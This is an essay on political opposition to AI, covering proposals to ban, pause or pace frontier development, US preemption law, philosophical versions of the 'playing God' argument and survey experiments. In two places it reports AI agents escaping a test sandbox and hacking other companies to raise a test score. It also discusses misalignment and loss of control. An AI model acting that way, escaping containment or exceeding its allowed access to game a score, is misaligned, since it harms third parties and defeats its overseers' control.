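# Opposition to AI across the political spectrum: the "playing God" argument, the environment, the fear of abuse, and the case for and against slowing down

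## What it means to halt AI, and three kinds of objection

In March 2026, Steve Bannon, a former chief strategist to President Donald Trump, signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of principles for keeping artificial intelligence (AI) under human control. The Progressive Democrats of America, the American Federation of Teachers and the president of the National Association of Evangelicals also signed it.

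Opposition to AI often comes from people who disagree about nearly everything else. They want to slow, restrict or stop it, but they don't all want to stop the same part of it, and their reasons differ. A farmer fighting a data centre down the road and a computer scientist who fears human extinction can both say "stop AI" and have almost nothing else in common.

### What there is to stop

Calls to halt "AI" are unclear because the word has several meanings. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) point out in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* that people use it for computing methods, single products, whole infrastructures and machines that don't exist yet, and often switch between these meanings without noticing. Their examples include vandals who left graffiti about burning data centres at Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal, and demonstrators elsewhere who carry pictures of killer robots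 alongside figures for the water that chatbots use. Luccioni and LaCroix conclude that if "AI" names no unified class of technologies, policies meant to govern "AI" are bound to fail. That seems too strong, since a legislator can define a narrower target, but the ambiguity is a good reason to be careful about terms.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time and the work of building the next ones. A single general-purpose system can write software, draft a letter and answer a question about medicine. Developers make such a system by training it, which means running an enormous number of calculations over text and other data and adjusting the model until its output improves.

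The most advanced AI models keep changing, so anyone who wants to regulate them has to decide which models count. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, does this by computing power. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train (a hundred million billion billion), counting any substantial modification afterwards. This measure is attractive because operations are fairly easy to count, but it is only an indirect measure of a model's abilities, which are what worry people. The bill would let a new official in the Commerce Department raise the threshold, but the summary lists no power to lower it. A developer who learned to train a dangerous model with less computing could therefore stay below the threshold.

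Superintelligence is AI that would outperform the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. A program that beats every human at chess doesn't qualify, because chess is only one task.

A data centre is a building full of computers. Many data centres now train AI models, and many run the finished ones, for example to answer a question somebody types to a chatbot. Data centres also store email and bank records. Luccioni and LaCroix trace the current building boom to a widespread belief that larger models, which need more data and computing, perform better.

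### Five ways to halt it

The most ambitious proposal is a ban on building superintelligence. The March declaration would prohibit its development until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. Such a ban would not affect today's chatbots or the data centres that run them, and it would allow a good deal of further progress. It is hard to tell where the ban would begin, because a developer can't be sure before training how capable a model will be. The declaration also rules out systems designed so that they can copy themselves, improve themselves without human involvement or resist being switched off, which is easier to check.

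A pause in training would apply sooner. Developers would stop making systems stronger than today's for some period, but existing models would keep working, so most users would notice little at first. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) describes a call from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for a globally coordinated agreement to pause or at least slow the development of new frontier models.

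A company can also pause alone. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the episode forced the company to pause its training. Every competitor remains free to continue during such a pause. The FRONTIER Act would allow compulsory pauses, also for one developer at a time. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model after finding an imminent risk of catastrophe. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, and renewal would require a new finding.

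Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier development without stopping it. The word caught on in July 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signers included senior executives. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they did not ask anybody to change speed now.

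Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since proposed a legal wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new frontier model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, adds that Anthropic has imposed a 14-day wait on itself and put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. The training delay is a short pause, so it is hard to separate pausing from pacing. They differ mostly in intent, since someone who wants pacing expects the work to continue.

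A moratorium is a legal ban on an activity for a fixed time or until a condition is met, and opponents of data centres have used it most. New York became the first state to adopt one when Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a one-year halt, according to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map*. A moratorium on data centres stops new construction in one place, but existing centres and the models in them keep running. Developers may also build in another state or country instead, a problem economists call leakage.

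Finally, a ban can cover particular uses of AI while training and all other uses continue. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees of the two rival companies then urged their employers to resist the same pressure. Anthropic set its limits as a condition on a customer, but a legislature could write the same limits into law.

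Support for one of these measures is a poor predictor of support for another. The farmer may have no view on superintelligence. The computer scientist may think a one-year building ban in a single state does nothing to reduce the risk of extinction, and may even regret the ban if construction moves somewhere with weaker rules.

### Three kinds of objection

An intrinsic objection is the claim that an act is wrong in itself, whatever its results. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, who signed the March declaration, came close to making one in its press release, where he accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families" (Hardin, 2026, *'This is What it Means to be Pro-Human' Declares Broad Coalition*). Transhumanists want to use technology to take people beyond the present limits of human nature. If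 replacing a mother or a priest with a machine is wrong in itself, it is still wrong when the machine is patient, kind and never makes a mistake. The argument that AI developers are "playing God", or taking a role that doesn't belong to humans, is usually intrinsic too.

A consequential objection is the claim that an act is wrong because of the harm it causes or risks. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors reason this way. They define "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model contributes materially to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

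They also separate two routes to that harm. One is abuse, where a person deliberately uses AI to do damage, for instance by getting a model's help with a biological weapon. The other is a model that acts without meaningful human oversight or evades the control of the people responsible for it. The usual worry behind the second route is misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims that its makers and users did not intend. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, draws much the same distinction and argues that neither danger has a fixed size. The risk of misuse depends on what safeguards developers put in place and how they test them, and the risk of losing control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can inspect it and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

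A power objection is the claim that an act is wrong because of who decides, who gains and who is not asked. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) is an unusually clear example because Karpf agrees with Amodei about a good deal, including that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely. Karpf objects to letting the AI industry regulate itself, and to taking direction from Amodei in particular, whose company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. That objection would presumably stand even if Amodei had picked the right speed.

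Luccioni and LaCroix are even more suspicious. They think that when the head of an AI company warns that AI could destroy civilisation, the warning works as advertising, since only a very powerful product could do that. They are probably partly right. But companies don't ordinarily advertise by delaying their next product. A warning can also be both good for business and true, so the company's interest in it is a reason to check the claim rather than dismiss it.

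Sorting objections this way is useful because each kind needs a different answer. If engineers made a model reliably refuse all help with biological weapons, people who opposed it for fear of those weapons would have one less reason to oppose it, but Karpf's question about who is in charge would remain. If the public took ownership of the company, or voters approved its plans in a referendum, that might satisfy Karpf, but it would not make the weapon harder to build. Neither change would answer Toscano's objection, if it really is intrinsic. To answer it, a defender of AI has to argue about the act itself, either by denying that AI replaces the human person or by showing that the principle would also condemn things the objector accepts, such as a good deal of medicine.

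In the declaration's clause on superintelligence, the condition about safety addresses a consequential objection, and the condition about public support addresses a power objection. Someone with an intrinsic objection can also sign today, because the clause blocks what they oppose. But if developers met both conditions, that person would still want the ban, while many other signatories would not.

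Better safeguards can answer a consequential objection because evidence could, at least in principle, settle it. This does not mean that present safeguards already do. OpenAI's agents broke out of an environment that was itself a safeguard.

People also mix their reasons. Gay Nicholson, who runs an environmental group in upstate New York, asked the governor not to leave small rural towns at the mercy of an "extractive industry" that gets rich at their expense. Her objection is partly about damage and partly about towns with too few staff to defend themselves. Asking what would change a person's mind helps separate such reasons. An objection that cleaner electricity and a quieter building would resolve is mainly consequential, but if the town would still want a vote, the objection is partly about power.

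### Who has the authority

In the United States, several levels of government have some power to halt any of this. Towns and counties control land use under powers their states give them, so they can refuse a data centre but have no authority over a model trained elsewhere. States have a general authority, known as the police power, to govern for public health, safety and welfare. California, New York and Illinois have used it to pass safety laws aimed at frontier developers. The federal government has only the powers listed in the Constitution, including the regulation of commerce between states, but within those powers its laws override state and local ones.

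Federal preemption occurs when a national rule displaces a state one. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for members of Congress, describes two forms. Preemption is express when a federal statute or regulation explicitly overrides state law. It is implied when a court infers the override from the structure and purpose of the federal law, either because federal rules fill the whole field, as in nuclear safety, or because the state law conflicts with them. A conflict exists when it is impossible to obey both laws or when the state law obstructs Congress's purpose. Supporters of broad preemption value uniform rules and the expertise of federal agencies. Opponents want states to be able to experiment and think that state governments answer more directly to voters.

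Preemption can also set a federal floor, which lets states adopt stricter rules than the national one but not weaker ones, or a ceiling, which bars stricter state rules. For anyone who wants strict limits on AI, that difference can matter more than anything else in a bill.

The term "AI moratorium" can be confusing because in American news in 2025 it often meant a proposed ten-year ban on state and local regulation of AI. The Senate struck the provision from a large budget bill on July 1, 2025 (Hung 2026, *State Autonomy in AI Governance*).

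President Trump then turned to an executive order in December 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In it, he argues that 50 different sets of rules are hard to comply with, particularly for start-ups, and that America is in a race it must win. He told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and the Commerce Department to deny some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones.

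Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says that no president has the authority to eliminate state laws. Based on the primer, Butler seems right about the order taken alone, since preemption depends on what Congress intended. The Federal Trade Commission has a subtler theory, that existing federal law already overrides some state AI laws by implication, which the courts would have to decide. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that a year of federal attempts had produced no statute by the end of November 2026. Federal pressure may still affect state laws. Colorado replaced its broad AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, after the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had sued and before any court had ruled, although the timing alone doesn't prove that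 the lawsuits were the reason.

The FRONTIER Act would be a fairly narrow statute. As first summarised, it would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in three areas connected with catastrophic risk: transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. States would keep their laws protecting minors and their rules for the businesses and people who use AI. In November Trahan went further and called for the federal rules to be a minimum, so that stricter state laws would survive.

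Data centres are mostly outside this dispute. Trump instructed the officials drafting a national AI law not to propose overriding state laws on child safety or, apart from general permitting reforms, on data-centre infrastructure. A town board or a governor can therefore stop a data centre from being built almost immediately. A ban on superintelligence would need action by at least Congress, and probably by foreign governments too, because a developer outside the United States could continue training models.

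## The "playing God" argument

Critics accused doctors and geneticists of "playing God" long before anyone made the charge against AI. The phrase nearly always expresses disapproval, but people can mean quite different things by it, and answering one objection often doesn't address the others. In *Playing God*, a study of the philosophical literature, Simons (2022) traces the argument to medicine, where it concerned how to allocate scarce treatments and therefore who would live. Many philosophers want to drop the phrase, and Simons quotes some who call it muddle-headed, a cliché or a "non-starter", but the public still uses it.

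### From the clinic to the gene

The Protestant theologian Paul Ramsey gave the warning its best-known form in *Fabricated Man* (1970), a book on the ethics of genetic control. He wrote that men "ought not to play God before they learn to be men," and that once they have learned to be men they will not play God. His ban is therefore permanent, since anyone wise enough to have the power would decline to use it.

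In June 1980 the heads of three national bodies, one Protestant and Orthodox, one Jewish and one Catholic, wrote to President Jimmy Carter about genetic engineering. The Supreme Court had just allowed patents on new forms of life. They referred to playing God only once, in a warning about people who want to "correct" the minds and societies of others by genetic means: "Those who would play God will be tempted as never before." Most of the letter is about who would control the experiments, who would profit, who would bear the harm and how anyone could recall an organism that reproduces by itself. The three leaders asked for public oversight and did not call gene splicing a sin.

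A presidential commission on medical ethics replied to them in November 1982 in its report *Splicing Life*. The commission had asked the three bodies to appoint scholars who could explain what was distinctively religious about their concern. It was not persuaded that gene splicing, the joining of DNA from different sources, was inherently inappropriate for humans, but it thought the objection deserved serious attention as a reminder that great powers bring great responsibility. A critic in The Christian Science Monitor's *Gene splicing* complained that the congressional hearings on the report were about how to proceed and hardly at all about whether to. That complaint fits the hearings better than the report, because the commission considered the possible reasons for calling the practice wrong in itself.

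### Trespass on God's prerogative

The most literal version of the argument goes like this:

1. Some powers belong to God alone, and people may not take them.
2. The power to create a new kind of life, or a mind, is one of them.
3. So people may not create one.

This version of the argument requires a God because, as the philosopher Gordon Graham pointed out, nobody can usurp God's function if there is no God. Believers still have to work out what God has reserved for Himself. If God alone may decide when people die, then vaccines and most surgery are forbidden, and very few believers accept that. *Technology results in 'playing God' if it denies reality*, an Our Sunday Visitor article by a Catholic parent of seven whose first child was born by emergency caesarean, notes that almost nobody objects to such advances. It suggests calling them "playing humanity" instead, on the grounds that God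 gave people stewardship of the earth and the ability to develop it.

The scholars who advised the commission similarly held that human beings are in some sense co-creators with God and have a duty to use their powers for human benefit. On this view, turning away from a possible cure for hereditary disease would need to be justified. This seriously weakens the trespass version of the argument, because the organisations that chose these scholars had themselves complained about playing God.

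A believer can argue more narrowly that medicine is fine but only God may make a soul. The British mathematician Alan Turing had already addressed a similar claim in a paper on whether machines can think (Turing, 1950). He called it the "theological objection": thinking is a function of the immortal soul, and God has given souls to people but not to animals or machines. Turing rejected all of this, but he tried to answer in theological terms. He argued that the objection limits God's power, because God could surely give a soul to an elephant if He saw fit, presumably along with a better brain, and could do the same for a machine. People who built such a machine, he argued, would usurp God's power no more than parents do when they have children, since in both cases they would only be providing "mansions for the souls that He creates".

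Turing's reply works against the claim about souls. If God decides where souls go, no engineer can take that decision away. Selmer Bringsjord, a cognitive scientist, thinks the objection is stronger than Turing and most later readers supposed, and defends it in *God, souls, and Turing* (2010). A more ordinary difficulty with the reply is that AI developers try to choose what their systems will want, which parents can't do for a child.

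Turing was also addressing what machines can do, not whether people should build them. The distinction matters for the next objection on his list, which he called "heads in the sand": the consequences of thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope they cannot think. Turing thought that people who argued this way needed consolation more than refutation. He was right that dreadful consequences are no evidence that machines can't think, but they may be a very good reason not to build machines that do.

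The trespass version barely applies to AI if AI is only a complicated tool, without a mind or a soul. But building a machine that had one would be a bolder step than genetic engineering, which rearranges living things that, on the believer's account, God has already made.

### Interference with nature

Some people make the argument about nature instead of God:

1. It is wrong to override the natural order.
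2. This technology overrides it.
3. So it is wrong to use the technology.

In *How to Play the "Playing God" Card* (2020), Mizrahi quotes a Pew Research survey respondent who said that nature had been selecting species for extinction over millions of years and that "we have no right to bring animals back and play God".

The commission found two meanings of "interfere" with nature, neither of which supports the objection to gene splicing. In one sense, people interfere with nature whenever they change anything, as an optician does by prescribing glasses or a surgeon by repairing a heart. In the other sense, nobody can interfere with nature, because everything people do, including gene splicing, follows nature's laws. The commission argued similarly that anyone who thinks mixing species is wrong in itself has to condemn the mule and the tangelo, a cross between a tangerine and a grapefruit.

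Defenders of the argument can reply that only some kinds of interference are wrong, but their argument then depends on explaining why those kinds are wrong. The political philosopher Michael Sandel tries to do this in *The Case Against Perfection*, an essay on the Catholic Education Resource Center's website. Sandel asks what stance human beings should take "toward the given world", and admits that such questions verge on theology. He worries that if people come to see their talents as products rather than gifts, they will lose some of their humility and their solidarity with the unlucky. Glasses are not a counterexample, since wearing them doesn't stop anyone from being grateful for their sight. But Sandel's argument depends partly on a prediction about how people's characters will change, and the prediction could be wrong.

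This version of the argument has the least to do with AI. As Mizrahi notes, engineers don't design AI to intervene in nature directly. It runs on silicon and electricity, and is no more unnatural than a bank's computer. The remaining worry is about human nature. An AI companion that replaces a friend could change how people live without altering their genes, which is fairly close to what Michael Toscano meant by supplanting the human person.

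### Acting beyond our knowledge

"Playing God" can also be a charge of hubris, or overreaching:

1. It is wrong to act as if one had knowledge, power or goodness that one lacks, when other people will pay for the mistake.
2. Using this technology safely would take more of those qualities than human beings have.
3. So people should not use it, at least until they have more.

The philosopher C. A. J. Coady showed how an atheist can make this argument. As Simons reports, Coady suggests that the non-religious think of "the attributes God would possess if there were a God", then point out that human beings lack those attributes and go wrong by acting as if they had them. Coady also wrote that if "playing God" is to be an interesting accusation, "it had better not collapse into just any form of wrong-doing".

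Mizrahi bases three critical questions about new technology on the "playing God" argument. In the traditional conception, God is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good, so to play God is to pretend that one can't lose control of a technology, be surprised by it or be tempted to misuse it. Could the technology get out of human control? Could it have consequences that nobody foresaw? Could people misuse or abuse it? Each "yes" strengthens the argument against using it. The answers also suggest what to do, since a risk of misuse calls for laws and a risk of losing control calls for safety engineering. One of Mizrahi's examples is the lethal autonomous weapon, which picks and attacks targets without a human decision and might "go rogue" or fall into the wrong hands.

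On this reading, "playing God" is an invitation to think carefully about how things could go wrong. That is sensible advice, but the word "could" makes the checklist far too easy to fail. A new vaccine could have unforeseen effects, and a surgeon could misuse a scalpel. To separate these from autonomous weapons, one has to ask how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and whether anyone could undo it, which is ordinary risk assessment. Mizrahi resists this conclusion and says that the "playing God" argument is about the gap between human beings and God, whereas an argument from consequences is about what an act will cause. This distinction is hard to believe because all three questions are about bad results.

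The commission had already reasoned that someone who knows how to do a thing but lacks the wisdom to do it lacks knowledge of the consequences or the wisdom to cope with them. The act is then wrong because of what it might lead to, not in itself.

The best defence of the phrase comes from the Catholic philosopher Joseph Vukov, whom Our Sunday Visitor quotes. Vukov says that playing God means "occupying a role we cannot fill", not meddling in forbidden things. A first-year medical student who performs a heart operation does something wrong even if the patient happens to live. Most of the wrong is the risk, but the student also claims a competence he doesn't have, which a table of risks would leave out. This matters in practice because people who overrate themselves also tend to underrate the risks. The commission kept the warning for a similar reason. *Splicing Life* says that people will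 one day suffer "if they underestimate their own ignorance and fallibility".

It is unclear how much ability would be enough, since nobody expects even a surgeon to be omniscient. Human abilities also grow, so an operation that looked like playing God in one century may be routine in the next. Simons discusses both difficulties and suggests that a defender of the argument doesn't need a fixed line if the warning is only that people may be attempting too much given what they know now. That seems right, but the argument can then justify a pause until people know more, not the permanent ban that Ramsey had in mind.

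The charge of hubris is more serious for AI than for most biotechnology. Genetic engineers in 1982 could not control where the genes they inserted into mouse embryos would land, but further research could reduce their ignorance, and they were more intelligent than the mice they altered. A superintelligence would by definition be better than its makers at nearly all the thinking they would need to do to check its work.

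Norbert Wiener anticipated much of this in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964). He was the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. The golem of his title is a clay figure that, according to legend, a rabbi in Prague brought to life, and Wiener called the machine its modern counterpart. His main illustration is W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple use a magic talisman to wish for £200. They get the money as compensation after their son dies in a factory accident.

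Wiener expected learning machines to take their instructions just as literally. He warned that a machine programmed to win a war game will pursue victory even if that means exterminating its own side, unless its programmers include survival in the definition of victory. This is an early description of misalignment. People normally catch such mistakes partway, because they can compare what they are getting with what they wanted. They can't do this with a machine they can't inspect until it has finished. Wiener also doubted fail-safe devices, which help only against dangers that somebody has already recognised. The OpenAI agents that hacked other companies for a higher test score pursued their goal literally, much as the monkey's paw granted wishes.

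### Power over other people

The three religious leaders of 1980 were mostly making a complaint about power:

1. Nobody may make momentous decisions about other people's lives without their consent, or without some way for them to object.
2. The people who develop this technology are making such decisions.
3. So they may not go on making them alone.

This is an objection to power, expressed in religious terms. The leaders asked, "Who shall determine how human good is best served," and doubted that private companies would set profit aside. The argument doesn't depend on belief in God, and it doesn't condemn medicine, because a patient agrees to surgery and voters can remove a government that requires vaccination. It is also not just a claim about risk, since citizens would still have a complaint against a wise and kind dictator who ran their country very safely.

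This argument has the weakness Coady warned about. The same complaint applies to a general or a central banker, so it is unclear what "playing God" adds except emphasis.

Even so, the complaint fits frontier AI better than most biotechnology. A patient can refuse gene therapy, but superintelligence would affect even people who had never used a computer, and nobody has asked for their consent. The closest case in biotechnology is a heritable genetic change, because descendants can't consent to it either. The commission wanted society to be able to give its own "informed consent" to gene splicing through an oversight body that geneticists would not dominate. A similar body for AI would partly meet the objection if it had the power to refuse permission.

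Wiener called the misuse of such power simony, after the sin of buying and selling church offices and the supernatural powers that go with them. He thought people commit its modern equivalent when they use automation for selfish gain or to unleash nuclear war. He objected to base purposes and to certain motives for automation, but he did not want to halt research. He wrote that people stifle human intelligence when they set fixed limits on their curiosity.

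### Chance and choice

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin was puzzled that people think playing God is wrong in itself, quite apart from any bad consequences, when it is so unclear what they mean. He took up the puzzle in Prospect's *Playing God* (1999), an essay on genetics, and again in *Sovereign Virtue* (2000). His answer can be put like this:

1. Morality depends on a border between what people choose, and must answer for, and what chance hands them.
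2. Some technologies move the border, because they turn matters of chance into matters of choice.
3. When the border moves, people lose their grip on who is responsible for what.
4. So they have reason to find such technologies deeply unsettling.

The commission's example of genetic engineering fits here. If it could greatly improve a child's mental skills, a level of ability that counts as normal today might count as a defect, and parents might be held responsible for something that used to be luck. Dworkin called the border between chance and choice "the spine of our ethics and our morality".

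On this argument, people have reason to be unsettled, but it doesn't follow that the technology is wrong. Dworkin thought it would be irresponsible to turn back. He wrote that playing God is playing with fire, but that human beings have done that since Prometheus, and that the alternative is "cowardice in the face of the unknown".

Dworkin's version of the argument doesn't depend on God or on risk, because even a perfectly safe technology could move the border between chance and choice. It does apply to vaccines. When many children died of infections, their deaths were bad luck, but a parent who refuses a vaccine today has made a choice. People got used to that change. Some philosophers expect genetic engineering to blur chance and choice so much that it ruins theories of justice that aim to cancel out the effects of luck. Theophilopoulou (2015) argues in *Does luck egalitarianism lose its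 appeal in the face of genetic engineering?* that Dworkin's own theory still gives plausible guidance. If so, people can adjust after the border moves, and Dworkin's argument is more a reason for patience than a reason to stop.

AI moves the border between chance and choice in both directions. A developer who shapes an AI system's character chooses what a parent mostly leaves to luck. But an official who hands decisions about loans or prison sentences to a model turns a choice into something closer to chance, because nobody seems to have made the decision. Wiener thought this was part of the appeal. He described a "gadget worshiper" who wants to avoid responsibility for a dangerous decision by handing it to a machine that he can't fully understand but takes to be objective. Wiener expected the official who starts the next atomic war to soothe his conscience this way. Scientists who splice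 genes have that excuse far less often, if at all.

### The lines a society needs

Philosophers have refuted the simpler versions of the "playing God" argument many times, but people keep using the phrase. Simons thinks this is because the refutations miss the point. The usual refutation denies that God exists or that any sharp line divides nature from human culture. Simons replies that people who talk of playing God need not believe either claim. They are defending what he calls a symbolic distinction, a line that a society draws because it has to draw one somewhere.

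Doctors have found that the transition between life and death is gradual, with a wide grey area that includes brain death, but a hospital still has to know whether to treat someone or release the body for burial. Similarly, no single ability separates persons from things, since people in a coma lack many of the usual ones, but the law has to decide who has rights. Simons suggests that religion has traditionally steadied such lines by presenting them as given from outside, so that people don't argue about them for ever. Scientists who cross or erase a line seem to claim religion's authority to draw it, which they can't really supply. When the biologist Craig Venter set out to make synthetic life, the campaigners of the ETC Group announced that "for the first time, God has competition".

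If Simons is right, logical argument will seldom change anyone's mind about this. He compares such a change of mind to a religious conversion, or to coming to love a painting. He advises scientists to tell different stories about their work. Biologists who call it "creation 2.0" should expect to be accused of playing God, but they may avoid the accusation if they present it as a continuation of old practices.

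This explains well why someone can hear about the glasses and the mules and remain unmoved, but it doesn't establish whether that person is right. A society may need some line between persons and things and still draw it in a terrible place. Slave-owning societies did, and they also often said that God had put it there. Simons accepts that lines can change and doesn't think the arguments are decisive. A drawback of his advice about stories is that it would work just as well for a dangerous technology as for a safe one.

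AI makes it harder to distinguish persons from things. Gene splicing mostly didn't, because an altered bacterium doesn't seem like a person. A chatbot answers questions, makes jokes and apologises as a person would, but its owner can delete it like any other software.

### Making minds

The passage in *Splicing Life* that bears most on AI is about whether genetic engineers might one day produce "virtual slaves", creatures partly human and partly animal that would do people's bidding. The commission noted that the mental powers that would make such creatures more useful than any existing animal would also make it harder to justify keeping them as servants.

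The same paradox applies to AI. Companies want a worker that can understand, plan and exercise judgement. If that worker also had feelings or interests of its own, they would have to justify owning it. Nobody can reliably tell whether an AI system has such feelings or interests, and quite possibly none does. Wiener had already described the kind of master who would want a servant that is efficient, never talks back and makes no demand for "a single thought of personal consideration".

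This is probably the best candidate for an intrinsic objection that passes the tests. The claim would be that it is wrong to create a mind and fix its desires for one's own convenience. It doesn't rule out vaccines or surgery, which create no minds, and it doesn't depend on belief in God. It also isn't about risk, because a mind made to serve might be perfectly safe and even content. One reply is that parents also have children for reasons of their own, and people have bred dogs to enjoy obeying them, which most of us don't consider monstrous. Another is that it is hard to say who is wronged, since the mind would not otherwise have existed. These replies challenge the argument, but they don't show that the objector is confused. The commission thought that troubling hybrids were too far off to settle the matter, and recommended further study of what makes human beings unique.

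Some scientists have cheerfully accepted the accusation. Simons quotes the ethicist Joseph Fletcher, who wrote "Let's play God", and James Watson, a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, who asked who else would do it if scientists didn't. Wiener, discussing a machine that played draughts, wrote that anyone who builds a machine to play games against takes on the function of a "limited creator". Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had worked on Google's self-driving cars, went further and founded a church devoted to a godhead based on AI.

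Engineers who call a program a god can be wrong, so their talk is poor evidence about the machines, though it is better evidence about the engineers. Someone who sincerely sets out to build a god is trying to make something nobody could overrule, which is what people who worry about hubris and unaccountable power fear.

### The Objectivist reply

The columnist Peggy Noonan wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that the people creating and funding AI "want, possibly unconsciously, to be God". New Ideal's *If Creating AI Is 'Playing God,' Make the Most of It* is a reply from the Ayn Rand Institute, which promotes Objectivism, Rand's philosophy of reason and self-interest. It fairly points out that Noonan has no real evidence about anyone's unconscious desires. It mainly argues that humans live by controlling the forces of nature, so calling that control arrogant amounts to calling humans arrogant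 for living as they do.

The essay's best example is anaesthesia. Religious critics in the nineteenth century opposed its use in childbirth because they thought God had ordained that women should suffer. The essay argues that if relieving that pain was playing God, people should do more of it. It also considers the harder case of Walter Freeman, who promoted a form of lobotomy despite poor results and warnings from more experienced colleagues, and hundreds of people died unnecessarily. On the Objectivist view, Freeman was guilty of foolhardy ignorance, not of playing God. Objectivists trace the idea that playing God is a sin to a superstition that independent thought offends a higher power.

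This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that interfering with nature is wrong, and to most claims of trespass. But the lobotomies count against it, because a doctor who operates on people's brains with far more confidence than knowledge is exactly the kind of person Coady and Vukov have in mind. The essay therefore still accepts the objection behind the phrase "playing God", even though it rejects the phrase. It also doesn't answer the complaint about unaccountable power or the problem of creating minds.

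An Objectivist would need some evidence that AI can be controlled before the comparison with anaesthesia could help. Anaesthesia gave doctors control over pain, but many people who want to halt advanced AI expect that its makers will not be able to control it. If they are right, building it would not be an exercise of control over nature.

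## Experiments on the aversion to playing God

Philosophical analysis of the "playing God" argument doesn't show how many people feel an aversion to playing God, or whether that aversion changes what they do. Waytz and Young (2019), in *Aversion to playing God and moral condemnation of technology and science*, ran what they believe were the first systematic studies of this aversion, all of them online and with Americans.

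### From ratings to donations

In study 1, 82 people rated how far each of 19 scientific procedures, such as cloning humans, counted as playing God. A separate group of 82 rated how morally acceptable the same procedures were, so participants couldn't adjust one rating to match the other. Procedures that were rated higher on playing God tended to be rated less acceptable. The correlation between the average ratings was -0.50, where 0 means no linear relationship and -1 means a perfect negative one. With only 19 procedures, the true correlation could be considerably weaker or stronger.

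In the second study, 365 people gave both ratings for four technologies. The correlation between the ratings was -0.45 for genetically modified (GM) organisms, -0.43 for vaccinating children, -0.25 for drones in warfare and -0.17 for technologies that warm the climate. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two ratings have in common, which is about a fifth for GM organisms and 3% for technologies that warm the climate.

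The drones are the closest example to AI in these studies, because participants read that the drones fire missiles autonomously. But people have many reasons besides playing God to object to missiles, so the result is weak evidence about attitudes to chatbots. Waytz and Young also acknowledge that someone may condemn a practice first and call it playing God afterwards.

For the later studies they wrote a seven-item questionnaire, the *Aversion to Playing God Scale*. People rate from 1 to 6 how strongly they agree that playing God is morally wrong and that it bothers them when humans try to take on God's role. Other items are about leaving some situations to a higher power, leaving life and death to God, letting a nonhuman authority govern some domains, and accepting that some matters lie beyond human influence. The remaining item, scored in reverse, is that humans should be free to intervene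 in everything.

In study 3, 304 people took this questionnaire and then decided how much to fund various government agencies. Those who scored one standard deviation higher gave the National Science Foundation 0.30 standard deviations less. They didn't give less to the Department of Labor or the Library of Congress, and they gave more to the Department of Defense, so high scorers didn't simply disapprove of everything.

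The effects shrank when real money was involved. In study 4, 275 people could keep a 30-cent bonus or give some of it to stem cell research or to a charity that reduces gun violence. Higher scorers gave less to stem cell research, but the coefficient was only -0.13, and it was not statistically significant without 11 people who made extreme donations. In study 5, 306 people divided 30 cents between two charities fighting vitamin A deficiency, one of which used GM "golden rice". Waytz and Young told them that golden rice was the better solution and that Nobel laureates endorsed it. Higher scorers still leaned towards the other charity, with the same coefficient of -0.13. That is under 2% of the variation in how people divided 30 cents, so it would be rash to infer from it how anyone will vote on a data centre.

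### Religion and politics

Religious conservatives' dislike of certain kinds of science could explain these results, so Waytz and Young controlled for religiosity, belief in God and political ideology. The link between "playing God" and moral condemnation remained. The donation results were less robust. The golden rice result was no longer significant with all three controls, and in the stem cell study ideology and the aversion overlapped too much to separate.

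Waytz and Young think atheists can share the aversion because nature or fate plays the same role for them that God plays for believers. That is plausible, but four of the seven questionnaire items mention God by name or in the phrase "playing God". It isn't clear what an atheist means by disagreeing that life and death are better left to God.

If the finding carries over to AI, moral unease about AI should turn up in both parties and among people who never go to church. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,519 American adults conducted in October 2025. Asked how risky AI would be for society, 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans chose one of the top two of five ratings. This fits the prediction about party, although a person can think AI is risky without thinking it is morally wrong.

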